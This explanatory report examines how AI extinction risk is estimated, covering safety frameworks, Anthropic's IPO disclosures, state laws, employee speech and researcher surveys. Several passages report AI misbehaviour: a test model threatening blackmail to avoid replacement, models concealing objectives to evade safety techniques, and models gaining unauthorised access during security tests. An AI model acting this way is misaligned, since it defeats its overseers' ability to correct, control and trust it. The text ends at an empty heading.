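In a safety framework, a frontier company lists the AI abilities it considers dangerous and the threshold at which each requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework covers help with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves AI. A model that reaches the "high" threshold needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "critical" also needs them during development. OpenAI aims to prevent "severe harm", which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also rely on capability thresholds. Companies can apply these thresholds without estimating p(doom), and the frameworks are not designed to produce such an estimate.

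System cards, which companies publish when they release a model, report test results. In the 2025 card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic described a fictional scenario in which the model often threatened to reveal an engineer's affair to avoid being replaced. This is useful evidence about one of the four claims in the argument for extinction, that a system may resist correction, but it does not show how likely extinction is.

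Risk reports come closest to giving a probability. In a report of about 100 pages, Anthropic assesses the catastrophic risk its AI systems pose in several categories. Anthropic has raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to Webull. It also rated the risk from automated AI research as low, but with less confidence than before, because its most concrete tests had stopped registering improvements in the models. The ratings are in words, not numbers, so "low" could mean one in a hundred or one in a million. Anthropic withheld one appendix entirely, listing it in the table of contents as "[Appendix redacted]".

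Anthropic's own staff have given much larger numbers. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at above 10%, Fortune (2026) reported. According to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*, he said the risk from current models was low and that he was worried about a superintelligence that AI systems help to build. His estimate is compatible with "low" because a risk report deals mainly with models the company already has. Someone could write such a report in good faith and still expect a later model to kill everyone.

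Some critics think these documents already dwell too much on catastrophe. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, argues that Anthropic's safety policy has focused since its first version on possible future disasters at the expense of harm from today's systems, such as ordinary chatbot errors. This objection to the policy's priorities does not depend on how likely extinction is.

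### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic published its registration statement for selling shares to the public, known as an S-1, on 26 October 2026 and amended it several times in November. Of its 335 pages, 93 describe "risk factors", compared with 38 of more than 250 for SpaceX (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). The section has about 69,800 words, while Meta's equivalent had 15,600 (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). The length alone shows little, because companies commonly list a sprawling set of risks before going public, according to Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida (CBS News, *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*).

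Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026) quotes the central sentence of the prospectus in full. In it, Anthropic tells investors that people "both within our organization" and outside it have raised concerns that sufficiently advanced AI could, without appropriate safeguards, "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Many headlines described this as a warning of human extinction, although existential risk also includes disempowerment. The sentence gives no probability or date, and it does not make clear whether Anthropic, as a company, shares the concern.

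Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, objected that the filing mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice. He thought Anthropic was playing down the danger to sound like a normal company. Amodei has been blunter in public, putting the probability that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.

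Anthropic was much more specific about the problems that could lead to such an outcome. It told investors that its models had become better at evading some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". The models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly do its research, including safety research. A misaligned model could therefore undermine that work or corrupt the training of its successors. Nolan also quotes a warning that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI accident. Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests, but said it had found no evidence that they were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks.

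Anthropic revised one disclosure within weeks. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reported that the company's 2 November amendment added that it might "imminently" meet its own policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". In an amended filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected of future models and its overall rate of progress. The passage doesn't mention extinction, but it is probably the most informative one in the filing for anyone worried about recursive self-improvement.

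### Why a risk factor is different from an essay

A company that sells shares to the American public must describe the material risks of the investment, roughly those a reasonable investor would consider important. If its registration statement contains a material falsehood, or omits something that makes it misleading, buyers can sue the company without proving that anyone meant to deceive them. Directors and underwriters can also be liable. An executive who publishes an essay about the future of AI does not take on this kind of liability. Once the shares are trading, investors can also sue over misleading statements made elsewhere, but generally have to show intent or recklessness.

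These rules give a company reason to mention every danger it can think of, because a warning helps protect it in court and an omission exposes it to liability. A listed risk factor is therefore good evidence that the company's lawyers thought the danger worth mentioning, but weaker evidence that its executives expect it. The government also does not vouch for the contents. The cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus".

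The law also affects how a company words its beliefs. In *Omnicare*, a 2015 case, the US Supreme Court held that a company can be liable for an opinion in a registration statement if it does not sincerely hold that opinion, or if the opinion is misleading because the company left out facts about its basis. If Anthropic had written that it considered the risk of extinction remote, an investor's lawyer could have cited Hubinger's post against it. Before the filing, The State of AI pointed out that securities law assumes the worst outcome is financial, and predicted that Anthropic would translate the danger into more familiar terms. Anthropic largely did so. In the passages that Ortutay quotes, it says that AI could advance faster than the company's ability to evaluate new models, then warns that this could adversely affect its business. Reporting that "concerns have been raised" carries even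 less legal risk, because nobody could dispute that they have been.

Investors bought $81.3 billion of shares at the offering on 19 November, and the price rose 17% on the first day. These figures do not measure how likely investors think extinction is. Even an investor who put the chance at 20% would have little reason to prefer another company's shares, because no company's shares would pay out after extinction. Mark Malek, the chief investment officer of Siebert, said in Axios' *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* (2026) that he was far less worried about AI ending humanity than about operational or security failures.

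### Three state laws

California became the first US state to pass a law specifically on frontier AI safety when its governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, according to FPF's *California's SB 53*. The law took effect in January 2026. A California Assembly analysis calls it a "very light-touch approach", much narrower than the vetoed SB 1047. Its heaviest requirements apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

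Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) sets out the law's main duties. Developers must publish a safety framework, updated every year, and a report on each new frontier model before or when they release it. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services reports of critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days, and summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. The public has no right to see these reports or summaries. A company that automates its own research will do so with internal models first, so outsiders won't see its assessment of the danger.

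According to Counsel Stack's copy of the statute, SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The harm must come from a single incident of certain kinds, such as help with a weapon of mass destruction, a serious crime committed without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading its developer's control. This definition covers both extinction and an accident that kills 51 people, so a company can comply fully without considering whether extinction is likely.

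New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version legislators passed in 2025 set the threshold for "critical harm" at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, but later amendments brought the law much closer to California's. Large developers will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Illinois's SB 315, a similar law, also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first to require annual independent audits of large developers, beginning in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). Auditors can check whether a company follows its framework, which California's law does not require.

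SB 53 does not require a company to estimate the probability of extinction or to reveal what its staff believe, and the main duties in New York and Illinois likewise concern frameworks, incidents and audits. SB 53 does forbid developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, unless the statements are reasonable and made in good faith. That could deter a company from publicly denying a danger that its own assessments describe, though someone would first have to discover the contradiction. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblower tips and the suspicions of California's attorney general.

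### What employees may say

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. The agreement barred them from disclosing that it existed, and they risked losing equity they had already earned if they refused to sign. Kelsey Piper of Vox revealed the terms that month. Altman said that he was embarrassed, that he hadn't known about the provision, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. The company then released most former employees from the promise. Kokotajlo, who now publishes probabilities for AI catastrophe, had refused to sign when he left, expecting this to cost him about 85% of his family's net worth. A few weeks later, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its own severance agreements had contained non-disparagement clauses and said it would not enforce them.

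On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They listed risks ranging from entrenched inequality to a loss of control "potentially resulting in human extinction". They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct, but much of what worried them was legal. They asked companies to drop non-disparagement terms that cover risk-related concerns, set up an anonymous way to raise those concerns with boards, regulators and independent experts, support open criticism, and not retaliate against people who go public after other channels have failed. The four signers who still worked at OpenAI were anonymous.

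SB 53 protects employees who tell regulators or their employer about dangers to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or about violations of the law (DWT, 2025). Only staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents get the full protection. A developer cannot use a contract to stop these staff from making such reports, and large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel. But SB 53 does not protect employees for talking to a journalist, posting on social media or calling an outside evaluator.

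### The OpenAI dismissals

In autumn 2026, OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, three members of its safety staff. Korbak and Balesni had worked on its investigation of the July break-in at Hugging Face, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the nonprofit OpenAI brought in to examine the incident independently. When the *Wall Street Journal* first reported the firings on 1 October, OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026).

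Korbak, Wang and Balesni replied a week later in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they deny leaking to the press and say they did not believe their dealings with outsiders went beyond their jobs. They say the company was still writing its rules for the Hugging Face investigation while they worked on it. Korbak says OpenAI told him in person, but not in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. Wang's case concerned an executive's email account. She says OpenAI gave her access for recruiting, its IT staff failed to remove it when she asked, and when she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she reported it within minutes. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems' reasoning open to inspection, and says senior people at OpenAI knew and approved.

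OpenAI rejected this account and told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct and several clear violations of its policies on handling information. It said publicly that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", as ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported, and that the work required a high degree of trust. It did not give details of the violations. Each side has an interest in its own account, and OpenAI holds the evidence that would settle the matter.

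Nolan (2026) argues in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that AI companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. That is slightly too strong, since METR published a detailed report on the break-in and California's law now requires incident reports to the state. But METR could investigate only because OpenAI allowed it to. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives later asked Altman to protect whistleblowers.

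The dispute is over confidential information, and none of the three says that OpenAI fired them for stating a probability of extinction. Hubinger could publish such a probability while working at Anthropic, but an employee who supported one with unpublished test results or details of a new model design would take a much greater risk. The public can therefore hear that an insider is frightened without hearing the best evidence for that fear, and has to decide how far to trust the speaker.

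### How many people inside believe it?

Anthropic's filing says concerns about existential risk were raised "within our organization", which would be true whether two employees had raised them or two thousand. No framework, risk report or state filing gives a more precise number. Formal documents can show that a company knows of a danger, which warning signs it is watching for and sometimes when it crosses one of its own thresholds. They are a poor guide to how many of its staff expect a catastrophe, or how strongly they expect it.

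Employees' silence is also an unreliable guide to what they believe. Korbak and colleagues fear that their dismissal has made their former coworkers at OpenAI afraid to speak. If they are right, fewer warnings from OpenAI could mean that its staff are less worried or only that they are more careful. A company could find out which by polling its employees anonymously and publishing the results, including the answers of those who think the risk is negligible, but SB 53 does not require this.

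## Surveys that ask AI researchers for a probability of extinction

Unlike people who sign a public statement, respondents to an anonymous survey do not have to agree on a text, and their employers do not find out what they answered. The longest-running survey of this kind comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, which in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 questioned researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. It selects people by where they publish, so it covers university researchers as well as company staff and can't show what the employees of any one company think.

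In 2016, Grace's team asked 352 researchers to suppose that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to give probabilities for five possible long-run effects on humanity. These ranged from "extremely good" to "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example of the worst. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a median probability of 5% for the worst outcome and 20% for the best. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* reports that the median for the worst outcome was again 5% in the 2022 survey, which had 738 respondents, and that another team got 2% with a similar question.

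### The 2023 survey

The 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), was much larger. The survey team tried to contact everyone who had published in 2022 at the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI or IJCAI, or in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. They collected about 21,800 names and found email addresses for 20,066, of which 18,459 worked. They offered participants $50 and received 2,778 responses in October 2023, a response rate of 15%.

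Nearly all participants answered two questions that mentioned extinction. One was the 2016 question about five possible outcomes. The other was chosen at random from three questions that asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". These three questions therefore measure existential risk, and the answers don't show how much of that risk is extinction. The general version gave the cause as "future AI advances". The loss-of-control version gave it as "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", and the 100-year version added "within the next 100 years" to the general version.

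| Question | Year | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Five outcomes: "extremely bad" | 2022 | 559 | 5% | 14% |
| | 2023 | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |
| General | 2022 | 149 | 5% | 15.7% |
| | 2023 | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Loss of control | 2022 | 162 | 10% | 20.5% |
| | 2023 | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Within 100 years | 2023 | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

On the five-outcome question, 38% of respondents gave the worst outcome a probability of 10% or more. On the other three questions, the share who answered 10% or more ranged from 41.2% to 51.4%. The 51.4% must be for the loss-of-control version, the only one with a median of 10%.

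About 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of this group still gave at least a 5% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. Respondents accepted some parts of the argument for extinction more readily than others. More than half thought that alignment was a very important problem or among the most important in the field, and more than half thought it harder than other problems in AI. But when Grace and colleagues listed eleven traits that some leading AI systems might have by 2043, taking actions to attain power was the only one that the median respondent considered less likely than not, and a system that does not seek power has much less reason to resist correction.

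Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, OpenAI released ChatGPT, the pause letter appeared, and hundreds of experts signed the one-sentence statement on extinction. If these warnings had alarmed other researchers, their estimates should have risen. The mean on the general question barely changed, and the mean on the loss-of-control question fell by about one percentage point. On the five-outcome question, the share giving at least 10% to the worst outcome fell from 48% to 38%. Over the same period, the year by which respondents gave machines an even chance of outdoing people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047, so researchers came to expect the technology much sooner without becoming more pessimistic about its effects. The 2022 samples for the general and loss-of-control questions were small, so a real change of three percentage points could easily have gone unnoticed. The warnings might also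 have raised estimates while something else lowered them.

*Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, AI Impacts' report on its 2024 survey, describes advanced AI in the rest of its title as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports on a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. In 2023, only about 35% of AI Impacts' respondents said that slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 38% preferred faster progress. The two surveys asked different questions, so the apparent large shift in opinion is uncertain, and researchers can want a slowdown because of job losses or misuse rather than extinction risk.

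### How the same answers give 5% and 16%

Suppose ten researchers give these probabilities:

0%, 0%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 40%, 80%

The fifth and sixth answers are both 5%, so the median is 5%. The ten answers add up to 163, so the mean is 16.3%. Four of the ten researchers said 10% or more. These invented answers give results close to the real ones for the general question. The two highest answers account for 120 of the 163 points. If the researcher who said 80% had said 20%, the mean would fall to 10.3% and the median would stay at 5%.

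A journalist could truthfully report that the typical researcher puts the risk at 5%, that researchers on average put it at 16%, or that four in ten put it at 10% or higher. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the headlines in January 2024 all used some version of the 5% figure. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) instead gives the mean from the 100-year question, 14.4%, and calls it extinction risk. A reader who saw both might think that researchers' estimates had nearly tripled, although both numbers come from the same survey. IFLScience also mistakenly called the 5% a mean.

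The median better describes a typical researcher, but the mean is more useful to someone who wants a single probability from a group of advisers and doesn't know which of them to trust. If ten advisers are equally likely to be right, one who says 80% adds eight percentage points to the combined estimate, however unusual that opinion is. That assumption is doubtful, because the extreme answers might come from the best-informed people or from the most careless.

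The median can also stay at 5% when opinion shifts a good deal, because so many people answer exactly 5%. The median on the five-outcome question was the same in 2016, 2022 and 2023, but the mean fell by more than a third between 2022 and 2023.

### What people who work on AI safety answer

People who work on AI safety give much higher numbers. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field, asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who let the organisers publish their answers, the median was 25% and the mean was 34%. Nine people said 70% or more. The lowest answer was 5%, the same as the median among conference authors.

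The summit question did not mention AI, so the answers include other dangers such as nuclear war. The attendees also disagreed about what counts as disempowerment. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance that humans would permanently lose control, and thought this might not make the future bad. Another thought a future without humans as they exist today would not count as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it. The typical estimate of the chance that everyone dies could therefore be much lower than the 25% median.

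Two surveys of safety researchers in 2021 show how much the results depend on who answers. A MIRI employee asked 44 people from six organisations, including OpenAI and DeepMind, how likely it was that AI systems would fail to do what their deployers intended and so leave the future drastically worse than it could have been. The median answer was 30% and the mean about 40%. The median was 70% among respondents from MIRI and 26% among those from OpenAI. At about the same time, another team asked 75 people from an overlapping set of organisations a broader question, which also covered deliberate misuse of AI. The median was 10% and the mean 23%, both lower than in the first survey, although a broader question should produce higher answers.

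The organisers of the two surveys identified several possible reasons for the difference in their results. MIRI staff made up five of the 27 people who named an employer in the first survey, but only one of 43 in the second. The second survey was also multiple-choice, with fourteen options below 10% and two above 90%, so respondents may have inferred that a low answer was normal.

These figures are high partly because of who chooses this work. Few people take a job preventing a disaster they consider impossible, so a survey of safety researchers mostly leaves out people who think the risk is negligible. A commenter on the summit results complained that the organisers had invited people partly for their agreement with one cluster of ideas, and that those people represented perhaps 30% of thinking in the field. Audiences also select themselves. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After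 a Public Event* (2026), people who came to a public event on AI risk at Harvard gave a mean estimate of 50.5% before it began.

The opposite bias can arise among people who build AI, since someone who thought the technology would probably kill everyone might well have chosen another career. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that expert surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential.

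But safety researchers may also give higher numbers because they know more about the subject. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that many AI experts, though highly skilled in machine learning, have had little exposure to the main concepts in AI safety. In the AI Impacts survey, people who had thought a lot about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave similar or somewhat higher probabilities than those who had not. Studying the arguments might have raised their estimates, or people with high estimates might have been more inclined to study them. Distinguishing these explanations would require surveying the same researchers before and after they encountered the arguments.

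Selection also affects which individual estimates the public hears. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists the p(doom) of eight well-known people, including Hinton, Bengio and Amodei, and all eight are at 10% or higher. The list omits LeCun, who considers the risk effectively zero. On AI Impacts' general question, at least half the respondents said 5% or less. Anyone who learns what researchers think from a list of famous names will get a more alarming impression than the survey gives.

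### Who did not answer

About 85% of the researchers who received AI Impacts' invitation in 2023 did not respond. If all of them thought the risk was zero, the true median would be zero. Grace, who has led all four surveys, replied to this and other criticisms in AI Impacts' *FAQ* in October 2025.

She points out that the response rate was ordinary for a survey of its size, and much higher than the 4% for a larger survey from University College London. The invitation described the topic as the future of AI progress and did not mention risk. Only about 15% of the people who looked at the questions left without answering any, and about 95% of those who answered at least one finished the survey, so few can have quit when they reached the questions about extinction.

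Her best evidence comes from people who had hardly considered the issue. The team asked respondents how much they had thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, and only 10.3% called it a particular interest. Among those who had thought about it "a little" or "very little", the median probability of extinction or disempowerment was 5%, the same as for all respondents, so people who were already worried cannot have produced the median.

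This reply works much better for the median than for the mean. Grace accepts that safety researchers are probably more likely to take part, and a few very high answers can greatly raise a mean. Removing the person who said 80% lowers the mean of the ten invented answers from 16.3% to 9.2% but leaves the median at 5%.

Grace's check also cannot account for people who refuse because they dislike the questions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, told Scientific American that he had read the 2023 questions and declined to answer because many of them took what he called the "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Grace doubts that many people decline for this reason. In 2024 her team asked those who declined to explain why, and two of the twelve who replied said they expected such research to do harm. One worried that it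 would publicize the idea of slowing AI, and the other that it would draw attention away from present risks to long-term ones. Twelve replies are far too few to estimate how common such objections are among tens of thousands of people.

Other differences in response rates probably matter less. Women responded at about two-thirds of the overall rate and expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad, but they made up only about a tenth of the researchers. People who took their first degree in Asia also responded less often, and they gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment, so correcting for place of study would raise the survey's estimates of these risks. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation because she generally does not answer emails from strangers asking her to do more work. She suspects that the survey attracts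 junior researchers, who get fewer emails or are keener to have their views heard.

### Who paid

AI Impacts has received money from Open Philanthropy and Effective Altruism Funds, which also support work to reduce existential risk from AI. Some researchers told Scientific American that this might have influenced the questions. Grace replies that money for such surveys has been easy to find, so her team has little reason to please anyone. She says much of the money went to respondents, and that it would be strange to spend about $100,000 on reducing bias and then introduce some to benefit the funders. The team also registered its analysis plan before collecting the data, which makes it harder to choose a convenient result afterwards.

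A sponsor could more plausibly influence the choice of subject than the handling of the answers. A team with other interests might never have asked for a probability of extinction, and might have surveyed different researchers. Mitchell objected that the six venues do not include FAccT or AIES, the main conferences on AI ethics. Researchers there tend to focus on harm AI is already doing, so including them might well have lowered the extinction figures.

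Grace's team also asked about more ordinary dangers. In 2023, 86% of the respondents who rated eleven worrying scenarios thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, the highest share for any scenario. Half of all respondents saw this list before the survey mentioned extinction. News coverage of the survey has still been mostly about extinction, and it is fair to criticize the coverage for that.

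### How much the wording matters

Dietterich also objected that some questions told respondents to assume that machines would one day outperform people at everything, which not every researcher accepts. He thought almost any answer to such a question could support an alarming conclusion. But only the five-outcome question includes this assumption, and its mean answer was 9%, the lowest of the four. Having to divide 100% among five outcomes probably lowered respondents' answers more than the assumption raised them.

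The median answer to the loss-of-control question was 10% in both years, compared with 5% for the general question. These answers are inconsistent, because any extinction that results from people's inability to control AI also results from advances in AI, so the loss-of-control answers should be no higher than the general ones. Different people answered the two questions, but they were assigned at random and the gap appeared in both years, so differences between the groups probably don't explain it. Mentioning a specific way for things to go wrong may make disaster easier to imagine. If so, the gap is partly an effect of wording, and neither number is a precise measurement.

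Wording had an even larger effect on forecasts of when AI would match people. Researchers forecast a 50% chance by 2047 when Grace and colleagues asked about every task, but by 2116 when asked about every occupation, even though an occupation is roughly a collection of tasks.

Another experiment raises a more serious doubt about the extinction figures. Researchers led by Ezra Karger asked college graduates to estimate existential risks from AI. Some first saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were nearly a million times lower than those of graduates who gave a percentage without seeing the examples. If AI researchers are equally suggestible, an answer of 5% may mean little more than that they consider extinction unlikely but possible.

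Grace doubts this. She argues that a researcher who meant 0.0001% and wanted to enter a whole number would type 0 or 1, not 5. Many respondents gave 10%, 20% or 50%, and it is hard to see how all of them could have meant tiny probabilities. She also notes that only one study has found such an extreme effect. Her argument makes it unlikely that the median is wrong by a factor of a million, but it does less to rule out that a respondent who typed 5% would have been equally content with 1%.

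Readers can also mistake estimates of other catastrophes for estimates of extinction. Grace says she cannot tell how much probability respondents gave to literal extinction, and that the share may be low because some wrote in about other catastrophes. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 272 experts judged 18 of 24 AI risks more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030 under business as usual. In that study, a catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. A stock market crash would meet that definition, so these percentages are not comparable to p(doom) estimates.

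### Can anyone estimate this probability?

Expertise in AI does not make researchers good at predicting its effects on the world. Grace and colleagues acknowledge this and cite research in which experts forecast their own subjects poorly. Their respondents' answers also differed so widely that most must be far from correct. About 55% of respondents said that people's concerns about future AI risks came from misunderstanding AI research to a large extent or almost entirely, even though most respondents gave at least a 5% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

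Averaging researchers' answers may not produce a good estimate, because people who read the same papers and news may all be wrong in the same direction. Averaging many poor guesses can work when the errors are largely independent and fall on both sides of the truth, as when a crowd estimates the weight of an ox. Dietterich doubts that most respondents do a careful risk analysis before answering, and the survey does not ask them to defend their numbers. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and later regretted it. He said the questions invited speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen, and that this distracted from more urgent problems.

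Narayanan and Kapoor argue that such probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from records of past crashes, but a forecaster of extinction has no such records and no established theory of how AI will develop. The forecaster has to rely on personal judgement, which they think is not a sound basis for a government to restrict what people may do.

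It is also very hard to tell whose judgement is good. Suppose one forecaster gives a 1% probability to each of 100 unrelated disasters and another gives 0.1%. Even if the first is exactly right, there is a 37% chance that none of the disasters happens, and the second will then look better. Forecasting tournaments can identify people who do well on questions that are settled within a few months or years, but that skill may not carry over to predicting an unprecedented catastrophe.

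Grace agrees that the forecasts are not very reliable, but argues that governments cannot avoid guessing, because letting companies build more capable AI as fast as they can depends on a guess about the danger just as much as stopping them does. Where no trustworthy model exists, she would rather use the stated guesses of thousands of informed people than the unstated guess of whoever is making the decision. She recommends treating the results as rough estimates that warrant urgent and more careful study, and warns against acting on the exact numbers.

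This concedes much of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. The remaining disagreement is about what governments should do before researchers finish that work. A legislator who wanted to base a costly restriction on the survey would have to say whether the restriction relied on the median, the mean or the most worried tenth of respondents, and why.

The survey is better evidence of what researchers believe than of the actual risk. Grace told New Scientist that a "general belief in a non-minuscule risk" was more telling than the exact percentage, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI ‘superintelligence’ would pose 5% or greater risk of extinction, researchers claim*. At least a thousand of the researchers who answered in 2023 gave a probability of 10% or more to an outcome as bad as extinction. Even if they are all wrong about the risk, their answers disprove the common claim that nobody who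 works in AI takes the danger seriously.

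## Surveys that ask AI researchers what worries them

A researcher who gives a 5% probability of extinction when a survey asks for one may hardly think about extinction otherwise. To find out what is on researchers' minds, a survey has to let them choose the subject. In the summer of 2024, a team at University College London (UCL) asked AI researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) report in *What are AI researchers worried about?* that only about 3% of those who answered named existential risk.

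The team distrusts AI Impacts' 5% median for reasons much like those Thomas Dietterich gave Scientific American. They object that asking for a probability of extinction treats researchers as forecasters and excludes other ways of thinking about risk. They suspected that a few powerful people dominate the public debate and that most researchers hold different views.

### How the UCL survey worked

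The team collected 43,325 AI papers posted to an online research archive between January 2020 and February 2024, then emailed a random sample of 99,516 of the papers' 165,226 authors. The survey ran from 20 June to 22 July 2024, and respondents were not paid. The reported response rate of 7.6% counts all 7,595 people who started the survey. Of these, 5,318 finished it, and the team analysed 4,260 responses, about 4% of the number invited. AI Impacts, which offered $50, got a 15% response rate in 2023.

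The respondents were a broader group than AI Impacts' conference authors. They included social scientists who study AI and people from other sciences who use it, though three-quarters said their job was mostly about AI. About 77% worked in universities or research organisations, so the survey mainly shows what academics think. The share naming existential risk was about the same in industry, according to Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*

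The open question was answered by 3,718 people. Software that groups texts by topic proved unhelpful, so the team sorted the answers by hand. One researcher began with a tenth of them and produced 65 categories, which the team discussed and cut to 51. Each answer could go into up to three categories. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, accepts that subjective judgement shaped the categories, and the paper does not report how often two people working separately would have chosen the same one.

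These are some of the results:

| Category | Share of answers |
|---|---:|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
| Privacy | 4.0% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Advanced AI | 2.0% |
| Safety (unspecified) | 1.6% |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% |

Existential risk ranked 16th, but closely related worries were counted in other categories. One respondent feared the "eventual disempowerment of humans" as AI systems become more capable. The team filed this under disempowerment, though it is an existential risk by the usual definition. Another wrote that AGI was approaching and "we are not ready in terms of safety", which the team filed under safety.

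The team did combine four worries about how people use AI (malicious use, misuse, overuse and uncritical use), and nearly 25% of answers mentioned at least one of them. Combining the last five rows of the table in the same way would give between 4% and 12%, depending on how many answers fell into more than one row. Even 12% is only half the figure for worries about use, so these fears would still be less common, but 3% is about the narrowest possible count of them. Some extinction fears may also be counted under "malicious use". A researcher who expects terrorists to design a plague with AI would belong there, and Karanam notes that few of the people who mentioned misuse said what kind they meant.

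### High risks and high benefits

The UCL survey also asked researchers to weigh AI's risks against its benefits. 87% said the benefits were greater or the two were balanced, and 9% thought the risks were greater. When the Office for National Statistics surveyed the UK public in 2023, the corresponding figures were 57% and 28%. Tech Brew (2025) breaks down the researchers' 87% into 54% who saw more benefits than risks and 33% who saw roughly equal amounts, so the combined figure can make them seem more optimistic than they were.

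"Roughly equal" is also an ambiguous answer. People might give it because they think AI will hardly matter, or because they expect AI either to cure most diseases or to kill everyone. Luye Bao and colleagues avoided this problem by looking at perceptions of risk and benefit separately in a 2025 study of 2,352 AI scientists, which O'Donovan and colleagues summarise. The largest group, 40.9% of the scientists, saw both high risks and high benefits, compared with 21.2% of the public. Another 20.6% of the scientists were simply positive, and 9.5% were sceptical of AI.

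If researchers think this way, they can be much more enthusiastic about AI than the public without being less afraid of it. UCL's results also fit this. Fewer than 1% of researchers thought AI could have no positive effect on people's lives, compared with 36% of the UK public. But when both groups chose from a list of possible harms, they agreed on the top three: disinformation, use of data without consent, and cybercrime.

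### Can 3% and 5% both be right?

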